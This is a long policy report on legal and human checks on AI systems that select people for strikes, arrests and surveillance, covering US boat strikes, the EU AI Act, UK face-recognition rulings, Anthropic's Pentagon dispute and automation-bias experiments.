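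President Trump says the United States is in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, and his administration has called the people on the boats "unlawful combatants", as CBS News reported. The ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes*, the civil liberties group's demand for the government's legal documents, quotes the administration calling cartels it has designated as terrorist organisations "non-state armed groups" and describing their actions as an armed attack on the United States.

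The designation does not create an armed conflict, because smuggling drugs is not fighting, even if the drugs kill many people. In *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*, about a lawsuit over the secret legal opinion behind the strikes, the Center for Constitutional Rights argues that the United States is not, and could not be, at war with the cartels.

Saul rejects the government's position too. In an interview with Baro (*UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul*, 2026), he said that firing missiles at civilians on boats is no different in principle from killing an alleged drug dealer on a street in Washington or New York. He also disputes the terrorist label, because organised crime is essentially for profit and usually lacks terrorism's political motive.

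Even in a real armed conflict, the people on the boats or their cargo would have to be lawful targets. The secret opinion reportedly relies on the cargo, treating the drugs as lawful military targets because they earn money for the cartels (The Intercept, 2025). A separate Justice Department memorandum, on the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, says civilians can lose their protection by "assisting in war-sustaining activities".

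Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects that reading, which does seem far too broad. If earning money for one side were enough, an army could attack factory workers because their taxes pay for weapons. Another Just Security analysis argues that the law of armed conflict does not apply, and that even if it did, the drugs, the boats and the people would not be lawful targets.

The rules for attacking a boat carrying four men and a load of cocaine depend on whether there is a war and what part the men play in it. In peacetime, US forces would have to try to stop the boat and arrest the men, and could kill them only if they posed an imminent threat to life. In a war, US forces could sink the boat without warning if the men were enemy fighters. If the men were civilians taking no direct part in the war, attacking them would be unlawful, and smuggling would still be a matter for the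 police.

*Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for the human rights group WOLA, shows that arrest was a realistic alternative. For decades the US Coast Guard and its partners have stopped suspected smuggling boats in the same waters. They order the crew to stop, fire warning shots if the boat keeps going, and can then have a sharpshooter disable the engine. Two retired officers quoted in the report say that more than 1,000 boats have been stopped this way without deliberate loss of life.

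These operations continue alongside the strikes. The military told the Defense Department's inspector general that it could not publicly explain how it decides which boats to strike and which to stop. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that interdiction "doesn't work" because cartels expect to lose 2% of their cargo. Even if he is right, human rights law does not let a state kill some suspects to deter others. The strikes are very hard to describe as a last resort while the same government can stop similar boats by disabling their engines.

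Official announcements up to 14 July 2026 covered 221 deaths in attacks on 67 boats. According to the announcements, 28 people initially survived. US authorities reported recovering three, killed two in a follow-up strike, and did not recover the other 23. Defense officials reportedly do not know the identities of many of the people they kill, but consider them all at least "affiliates" of terrorist organisations. Isacson and Walsh call the strikes murder, but their figures come from the government's announcements.

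The United States could also argue, as it has long maintained, that the covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. The committee disagrees, and considers that a state's duty to respect the right to life extends to people abroad if its military activities affect their lives in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. That would include the people on the boats.

### Whether policing should borrow wartime rules

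Humanitarian law sets out detailed duties for the period between selecting a person and acting, such as verifying the target and calling off a mistaken attack. These duties could be useful outside armed conflict even if human rights law is stricter, because a police force that buys software to select suspects may have no equivalent routine.

The main objection to borrowing these duties is that they come from humanitarian law, which "tolerates the taking of human life during armed conflict", as Schabas, a scholar of international law, puts it. Borrowing them could therefore lower protection. For example, a police chief with 500 names and ten officers might say that a quick look at each file was the only "feasible" check, and then arrest all 500 people. Under human rights law, a shortage of officers does not create reasonable suspicion, so the chief could not arrest anyone the officers had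 not properly investigated.

The terms themselves could also do harm, because a police force that describes suspects as targets and mistaken arrests as collateral harm may more easily accept a certain number of mistakes. In the boat strikes, a government went much further and used the language of war to claim wartime powers.

One reply is that police could borrow only the procedural duties and none of the permissions. They should not adopt any rule that could ever make it lawful to act against someone whom human rights law protects. They could adopt a duty to confirm a suspect's identity again at the door, because it can only prevent an arrest, and a duty to call off the operation when the facts no longer match the file. They should not adopt wartime proportionality, which would let them accept bystanders' deaths in exchange for an operational advantage, or any rule that selects people by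 membership in a group alone.

This reply is legally convincing, but in practice a police force might treat a completed checklist as a substitute for grounds. An officer who has confirmed the landlord's name, face and address has met the duty to verify her identity, but still has no reason to arrest her. Any law that introduces these duties should therefore state that they apply in addition to the requirements of reasonable suspicion and judicial approval. It should also leave out the word "feasible", or at least make clear that officers who cannot complete a check may not go ahead.

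### Bringing human rights standards into war

Others would apply peacetime rules in war. Because the right to life continues to apply in war, the committee considers that states should generally disclose how they select the people they attack, including their criteria, the legal basis for specific attacks, how they identify fighters, and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. States must also investigate suspected violations.

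Israel's Supreme Court imposed a similar requirement in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It held that the army may not kill a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if it can use less harmful means, such as arresting and trying him. The court accepted that an arrest may sometimes be impossible, or too dangerous for the soldiers or for people nearby. It thought arrest might be especially practical under occupation, where the army controls the area.

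Murray, in *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States’ Decisions to Deploy AI*, would apply human rights law earlier, when a state decides whether to deploy an AI tool at all. For an army, this would mean showing what the tool is for and why a less harmful method would not do. A weapons review covers part of this but does not usually include asking whether the army needs the weapon.

Armies can reasonably object that soldiers in a firefight can't stop to consider arresting each enemy. A rule that ignored this would probably lose soldiers' respect. Opinio Juris' *The Human Rights Committee’s General Comment No. 36* (2019) says the committee should have separated the rules for combat more clearly from those for law enforcement. Like the committee, it treats killings consistent with humanitarian law as generally not arbitrary, so on this view human rights law adds little to the rules on whom soldiers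 may kill in battle.

Disclosure has a drawback too, because if an army announced that frequently changing phones raises a person's score, militants would keep their phones. But an army could withhold such details and still publish who sets the cut-off, how often it changes, what share of a random sample turned out to be wrong, and what an officer must check before approving a name.

The case for human rights standards is strongest when an army has time and control. They are hard to apply to an enemy soldier who is shooting from a trench. But when Where's Daddy? has tracked a man for days, officers can consider whether soldiers could capture him and, if not, whether the army could strike him away from his family. Existing rules on precautions already require the army to consider the second option where feasible. Human rights standards would add a duty to consider capture, though in areas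 the army does not control, officers would often conclude that capture is too dangerous.

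## What checks do police, border and intelligence agencies make before using such a system?

Police and border agencies must make partial checks under data protection law, equality law and, in the European Union, a law on AI. No treaty obliges them to review new software the way Article 36 obliges an army to review a new weapon. Some of these checks are stronger than a weapons review because a judge or regulator outside the agency can enforce them. But many of the European checks won't apply until December 2027, and intelligence agencies are exempt from most of them.

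### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Its bans on predicting crime from profiling and on most live face recognition by police have applied since February 2025.

Police may not use AI to assess how likely a person is to commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on personality traits or on profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone from their personal data. They may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

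Suppose a police squad received the 500 names in an EU country where belonging to the armed group was a crime. The ban would probably cover the program, because it scored people only on their phone records. If a witness had already reported weapons in the landlord's house, police could use the program to help assess that report.

The word "solely" weakens the ban, because an agency could have an officer glance at each name and argue that the assessment no longer relied on profiling alone. A court would have to decide whether a glance is enough. The ban also covers only predictions about people, so police may still use software to predict which streets will have burglaries.

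The rules are more detailed for live biometric identification in public places, which mostly means face recognition cameras. Police may use it to search for missing people and specific victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the practice, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop and delete the data.

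London's cameras would probably not qualify under the EU's Act, which allows searches only for specifically targeted individuals, because their watchlist includes registered sex offenders whom officers only want to check on. Some UN experts want states to go further than the EU. Lyra Jakulevičienė, who chairs a UN working group on business and human rights, called for "clear red lines" on live face recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing, according to Biometric Update's *UN cautions govts to safeguard human rights in AI procurement*.

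The live-camera ban also leaves out searches of recorded footage and border-control areas, which do not count as public places. Under this rule, a border agency therefore does not need a judge's permission to scan every face in a passport hall.

### Conformity checks and impact assessments

The Act classes most other software that selects people as high-risk, including software that searches recorded footage for faces, profiles people in criminal investigations, or assesses the security risk a traveller poses.

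Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Suppliers assess most police and border software themselves. Biometric systems need an outside check if the supplier has not fully applied recognised European standards. A public regulator does this check when the customer is a police or immigration agency.

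The agency must carry out its own fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment must describe how and how often the agency will use the system, which groups the system may affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. A European agency that bought a program like ELITE would have to consider the possible harm to families living at an address that the software wrongly lists for someone else. The agency sends its assessment to the regulator but does not have to wait for approval.

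These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to National Law Review. High-risk AI built into products has until 2 August 2028, according to the industry association Leaseurope. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the amendment, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment did not weaken the existing bans. *Digital Omnibus on AI* shows that the amendment added two bans concerning sexual images, which are unrelated to selecting people.

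The delay could affect some systems for longer than 16 months. The Act as first adopted gives authorities until August 2030 to make systems that were on the market before the start date comply. An agency that bought a program in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before most of the high-risk duties applied, unless the supplier significantly changed its design.

### Data protection assessments and the Bridges case

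Data protection law in the EU and Britain requires a police force to write a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, the risks to people and the measures that will reduce those risks. If the risk remains high, the force must consult the data protection regulator before it starts.

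The force writes this document itself, so it can easily treat it as a formality, but a 2020 ruling showed that British judges will look at what it contains. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had sued South Wales Police after its live cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff that included him. The Court of Appeal ruled for him on three points.

The court's main objection was that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category was people "where intelligence is required", which could cover almost anyone. The court also found the impact assessment defective because the force had wrongly assumed it was not infringing people's right to privacy, and so had not properly assessed the risks. The force had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex,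 as British equality law requires.

The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the police still had their own duty to check. Weapons reviewers often face the same secrecy, but in Britain anyone the cameras have scanned can take the police to court for ignoring this duty.

The court did not rule that live face recognition was unlawful. It considered the intrusion on Bridges proportionate because the cameras had affected him very little. The police could fix the faults by writing better rules and doing the missing checks.

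### The challenge to the London police

London's police later wrote more detailed rules, and the High Court upheld them in April 2026. The claimants were Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. In February 2024 the cameras had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

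They argued that the policy still gave officers too much freedom. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges disagreed because they considered the policy's rules "a far cry" from an officer's hunch. The police may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence indicates that a wanted person is likely to be. The policy also sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior officers to assess whether each deployment is proportionate.

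The ruling covers only the policy that the force adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached equality law, and the judges stressed that it was not for them to decide the merits of the technology. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

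So a force can satisfy the court with a policy it wrote itself. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, wants police to use face recognition only if a specific law authorises it and sets out when they can use it. This seems the better rule for a tool that scans millions of people, because a police force can change its own policy much more easily than it can get a law changed.

The British government now plans such a law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promises an independent watchdog, a binding code of practice and independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. Police could use face recognition only where they believe wanted people might be present. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases ask a court to stop it using the technology.

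In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans but lists what is missing. He asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a technology works well enough, and whether the watchdog will have the money and expertise it needs. His second question matters most for misidentification, because a bias test can show that a program treats groups equally even if it is wrong too often about all of them.

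Police forces also do not always follow the rules. Police inspectors found in November that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, Bot Mutiny reports. Innocent people can therefore remain in the database that the software searches.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The main rules for US federal agencies are in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They concern "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum treats many law enforcement uses, including biometric identification, as high-impact by default.

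Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, its data and its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must formally accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

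An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, but the agency must report the waiver to the White House and publish a summary. An agency could also try to avoid the requirements by arguing that a program's output is not a principal basis for its decisions. ICE might argue this about ELITE because officers still decide whom to arrest, even though the program's map helps determine where they go.

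A pre-use check does little to protect people if an agency deploys the software before finishing it. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning app, as high-impact and already in use, although ICE had not finished its impact assessment. The April deadline had not yet passed, but officers had been scanning faces with the app since the previous year.

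The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, or to state and local police, who made most of the known wrongful arrests. A city's police department may have to follow a state or local law, or it may have no specific rule to follow.

### How the checks compare with a weapons review

The points that matter most are when the check happens, who decides, how independent they are, what the public learns, whether anyone can refuse, and whether a change triggers another check.

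| Check | Timing | Who decides | Independence | Publication | Power to refuse | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons review | Before adoption, ideally during development | The state's own reviewers | Usually inside the defence ministry | Usually secret | A refusal should end the project | After significant changes, though practice varies |
| EU conformity assessment | Before sale or first use | Usually the supplier | Low, except for outside checks of some biometrics | Police and border entries go in a non-public register | A system that fails may not go on sale | After a substantial modification |
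| EU rights impact assessment | Before first use | The agency | Low, though a regulator receives it | No general duty | None of its own | When the facts it relies on change |
| EU authorisation of live cameras | Before each use, or within 24 hours in an emergency | A court or independent authority | High | Yearly totals | Police must stop and delete the data | Every use |
| Data protection assessment | Before processing starts | The police force | Low, unless it has to consult the regulator | No general duty | The regulator can intervene | When risks change, as good practice |
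| US impact assessment | Before use | An agency official | A reviewer from the same agency | A public list of uses, with exceptions | The agency must stop or obtain a waiver | On a schedule the agency sets |
| UK court challenge | Usually after use has started | Judges | High | Published judgment | Judges can rule the use unlawful | Only if someone sues again |

The EU's authorisation process for live facial recognition is stricter than any weapons review in that an independent judge must approve each use and can refuse it. It resembles a search warrant more than a product test, because the judge considers a particular search, such as one for a kidnapper. But the judge assumes that the software works, and may never learn how often it leads police to stop the wrong person.

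The other assessments look more like weapons reviews and share their main weakness, which is that the organisation that wants the system usually assesses it. The EU's conformity assessment is worse in this respect because the seller often carries it out. A military lawyer reviewing a weapon may face pressure from colleagues but does not earn money from the sale.

None of these checks sets a maximum error rate for selecting people. But a civilian agency could measure precision more easily than an army, because it can follow up on the people it stops. The checks would be much more useful if they required the same evidence of precision that a weapons reviewer should request.

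Checks also may not be repeated when officers change a cut-off score. The EU requires a new conformity assessment only if the supplier did not plan for the change in the first assessment and the change affects the system's compliance or purpose. If a supplier designs a program to work at any cut-off from 60 to 95, an agency could lower the cut-off from 90 to 65 without a new assessment. The agency would probably have to update its own impact assessment, but nobody outside the agency would need to approve the change.

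### Exemptions for defence and national security

The AI Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a 2024 treaty that countries outside Europe can also join, excludes national defence. Governments may also choose not to apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect human rights law.

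Secrecy does not justify exempting these agencies from checks, because a security-cleared inspector could do them. Defenders of the exemptions are right that an intelligence service cannot publish which phone patterns it looks for, and EU countries never gave the EU responsibility for their national security. Just Security argues that the greater risks of security uses call for stricter limits, and that governments have done the opposite.

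The exemption matters most in counter-terrorism, because governments can treat that work as either policing or national security. The AI Act's rules for law enforcement apply if a police force uses a program to flag a student as a possible terrorist, but they may not apply to her selection if an intelligence service flags her with the same program and passes her name to the police.

Data protection law often has the same gap. Many such laws restrict fully automated decisions that have serious consequences, but seven of the 14 African countries in a survey cited by Just Security limit the law's scope for national security. Britain's intelligence services have a looser duty than its police, and need only consider the effect on people's rights before they start a new type of processing. Their most intrusive surveillance requires a warrant approved by both a minister and a senior judge. The minister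 and judge decide whether the service may collect the data, but they don't usually assess whether its software can distinguish terrorists from journalists.

Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur, discusses civilian and secret uses together in *Facial Recognition Technology* (19 June 2026), a paper on protecting human rights in law enforcement, counter-terrorism and national security. In an interview reported in Oostrom-Kwok's *How AI is reshaping counter-terrorism and why human oversight matters*, Saul said governments that use AI for security should have specific laws, meaningful human oversight, and independent regulators with enough expertise to monitor the systems. He also wants the algorithms to be explainable and transparent, so that people can complain and seek a remedy.

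A weapons review has no equivalent to that last safeguard, because the people a weapon may strike have no part in the review. It would be hard to tell every suspect in a terrorism investigation that a program had flagged them, but a regulator could still examine complaints in secret, as some countries' surveillance tribunals do, and order the agency to delete a wrong entry.

### When an army's software is sold to the police

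According to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, a military system comes within the Act once someone uses it for law enforcement. Suppose a company builds a program that ranks phone users for an army, military lawyers approve it, and the company then offers it to a police force in an EU country. If the company sells one version for both purposes, the product has to comply with the Act, although the army's own use remains exempt.

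From December 2027, the company would therefore need a conformity assessment, and the police would need a rights impact assessment. The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone already applies and might rule out the program. Data protection law would also require an assessment before the police loaded anyone's phone records.

The army's approval should count for very little in any of these checks, because its lawyers applied the rules of armed conflict and may have relied on tests in a population with far more members. The test results may also be classified. Under the Bridges ruling, a British police force that could not see them would still have to find out for itself whether the software was biased.

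In the United States, a federal agency using such a system would have to follow the rules on high-impact AI, but those rules would not stop the vendor from selling the same system to a local police department.

Privacy International (2026) told a UN meeting in June that face recognition and other mass surveillance of public places now help supply the data for military AI. Scans of people on their way to work could therefore be used to train a system that civilian regulators are not allowed to examine.

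### Suppliers' conditions of use

Companies that sell or license AI can set their own limits on its use, and these can apply to the military and intelligence agencies that the law exempts. Anthropic tried to keep contract terms that prohibited the US military from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

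In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

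Anthropic's court brief (2026) explains that Hegseth made two designations under different laws, and the company had to challenge each in a different court. A federal judge in California suspended one in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation for what Anthropic had said. The judge also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The department kept negotiating a contract immediately after acting against Anthropic, which the judge thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

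Anthropic did worse in Washington, where a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed the military's needs during a war against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the majority found "ample support" for excluding Claude.

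The rulings are in tension, but both can stand because they concern separate decisions under separate laws. The government made this argument to the appeals court after losing in California, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government. For now, the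 September ruling stands and the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

The government has a serious argument that it should decide, rather than the company. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and an army cannot base its plans on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. But the government could have dealt with that risk by buying from someone else. The "any lawful use" clause also gives less protection than it may seem to, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons and the government decides for itself what the law allows.

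Compared with a weapons review, a supplier's condition is more independent of the army and can apply for as long as the contract lasts. But the supplier wants the sale and can change its terms whenever it likes. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers before the dispute. The ruling may also make other companies more cautious. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

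Even if Anthropic wins, its two conditions, which cover surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, would not restrict most target selection. The strike cell could still use Claude to rank the 500 people if they lived abroad and an officer approved each name.

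## Does human approval prevent mistaken selections?

Human approval prevents some mistaken selections, but experiments give little reason to rely on it alone. In those experiments, people who checked a machine's answers caught some of its errors, accepted many others, and overruled some answers that were right. To stop a mistake, an officer has to recognise that a name is wrong and be free to reject it. The main proposals for human control differ in how far they make that possible.

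### What the approver needs

In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 urged diplomats in Geneva to require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, based the idea on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. By this standard, an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it would not be exercising meaningful control.

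A background paper by Article 36 (2016) listed the main elements of meaningful human control, which include accurate information, timely judgement and accountability. The group worried that governments would otherwise define "attack" so broadly that human legal judgement meant nothing, which could let one approval cover hundreds of people. But "meaningful human control" still had no agreed definition when the ICRC (2018) discussed it on its blog, and Article 36 itself calls the phrase a "placeholder" in *Evaluating human control*.

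The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise such levels of judgement. US officials have argued that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgement when setting up a weapon without controlling it by hand afterwards. For civilian uses, the EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems from December 2027.

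| What the person needs | Meaningful human control (Article 36) | Appropriate human judgment (US) | Human oversight (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Accurate information on the intended outcome, the technology and the context | An interface that trained operators readily understand | The ability to interpret the output correctly |
| Time | Timely judgement, with a chance to intervene | No stated minimum | No stated minimum |
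| Authority to refuse | Implied by the chance to intervene | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Power to disregard or reverse the output |
| Knowledge of how the system errs | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Training in the system's capabilities and limits | Understanding of its limits, and awareness of automation bias |

None of the three documents specifies how long a reviewer should spend on each name. The US directive also covers only weapon systems and excludes cyber tools, so it does not apply to software that merely ranks people for a strike cell or a hacking unit.

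Brehm goes further and wants people to stay involved closely enough to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decision in the case at hand. An officer who knows only that a man scored 87 could not do that. This seems the most useful of the standards, because a supervisor can test it by asking the officer why a particular person is on the list.

### Experiments with unreliable advice

The best recent evidence on future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

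Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

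Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, and people who are confident in an answer have less reason to abandon it, though the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training.

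People did far worse in an older experiment that simulated drone strikes, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Each participant saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on every image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

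| Result | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

It was understandable that the participants changed their minds. They were unsure of their memory, nobody had told them that the robot was guessing, and those in the online experiment rated it as more capable than themselves. People should often defer to a better-informed partner, but these participants had no evidence that the robot was better informed, and they never learned whether it had been right. Officers who approve targets may also rarely learn whether the system's selections were right.

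Participants in the aircraft study could compare the wings and tail with a guide, while those in the drone study had only their memory. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. People seem to resist bad advice better when they can check the facts themselves.

### Checking a machine's face matches

Face matching is closer to what police and border officers do. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. The researchers had told them its accuracy.

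The system's help raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below what the system achieved alone. On the pairs the system got wrong, its help lowered their accuracy by 44% of its initial level when they had seen the faces for two seconds, and by 31% when they had seen them for ten. That difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the study can't establish whether less viewing time makes people accept more errors. Confidence had a clearer effect. When the system was wrong, people switched to its answer in 33% of the cases where they had called their first answer a guess, but in only 6.7% of those where they had been definite.

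Telling people how accurate a system is does not seem to help them find its mistakes. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told 94 students that a face-matching system was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Its actual accuracy was always about 93%. The descriptions made no significant difference to how well the students did. When the system was wrong, they did worse than they had without help. In another experiment, with 75 people, adding a similarity score improved accuracy by about one percentage point but did not help them catch the system's errors.

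An overall accuracy figure doesn't help an officer tell which of a system's selections to doubt. Knowing that the system often goes wrong when a man has given his phone to his brother would be more useful, because the officer could then look for signs of that.

The most recent study found that reviewers make mistakes even without automation bias. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had rated very similar. The reviewers did not see the algorithms' results, so automation bias could not affect them, but they still wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs that would pass only a loose threshold and 21% of those that would pass a strict one. The false matches that remain under a stricter threshold look more like the right person, so reviewers miss a larger share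 of them.

A strict threshold is still much safer overall. In a million comparisons between different people, about 900 would fall in the study's loosest band and 9 in its strictest. At those rates, reviewers would let through about 77 errors from the loose band and 2 from the strict one. But an agency that already uses a strict threshold should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the errors. It should also test its reviewers with the algorithm it plans to buy. At the strict setting, reviewers accepted nearly twice as many errors from some algorithms as from others that were about equally accurate.

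Police searching for a suspect usually see a list of candidates instead of one pair of faces. The Italian police system returns 50 candidates from more than 10 million images, each with a similarity percentage that officers are sometimes told to ignore. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tested different layouts on 180 untrained people. When the right person was not on the list, participants picked fewer innocent faces if they saw several at once than if they saw one at a time. Each group had only 20 people, so this is at best suggestive evidence that an agency can change its error rate without changing the algorithm.

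### From volunteers to trained officers

These experiments can show that adding a person to the process does not by itself remove a machine's errors, but they can't measure how often a trained intelligence officer would miss one.

Officers may do better than volunteers because they know the subject and have more at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts doing tasks from their own field. Three of the nine that found bias also used such experts, and the bias they found was weak. Many of the others relied on online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

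*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research in which passport officers were no better than untrained people at matching faces, while specialist facial examiners were much better. An agency therefore can't assume that years in the job have made its officers good at matching faces.

Officers' own accounts of their independence are also weak evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often said they distrusted a robot's moral advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people may defer to a machine without noticing, and they may be warier of its moral advice than of its identification of a man as a member of an armed group.

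Laboratory experiments may underestimate officers' skill, but they may also overestimate officers' vigilance, because they leave out conditions that could make officers perform worse. Volunteers finish in half an hour, and no commander is pressing them for more targets. They also see errors often, whereas an officer may approve dozens of correct names in a row and stop checking.

### What 206 hours of checking could cover

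According to one officer quoted in the Lavender investigation, the list of potential targets peaked at 37,000 names, and he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Checking the whole list at that speed would have taken about 206 hours, which ten people working eight-hour shifts could finish in less than three days.

The calculation depends on the accuracy of both figures. Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds per name were probably wrong. On their reading, Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. The problem would then lie in the rules officers worked under rather than in their individual reviews, but a low standard of confidence would still let through names that nobody had examined closely.

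Suppose an officer does have 20 seconds for the four elements of verification. He can't gather new information in that time. Nor can he judge how reliable the existing information is, because he would need to read the intercepted messages and find out who had been using the phone. He can't make the legal characterisation either, because he would need to know what the man does in the group and only has time to read a label. For the fourth element, fixing on the individual, he can listen to a recording and confirm that the voice is male.

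Twenty seconds might be plenty of time to decide whether two photographs show the same person. According to Hua and colleagues, people under no time pressure usually take five or six seconds. An officer can compare faces on the spot, but finding out whether someone fights for a secret organisation requires evidence that is not on the screen.

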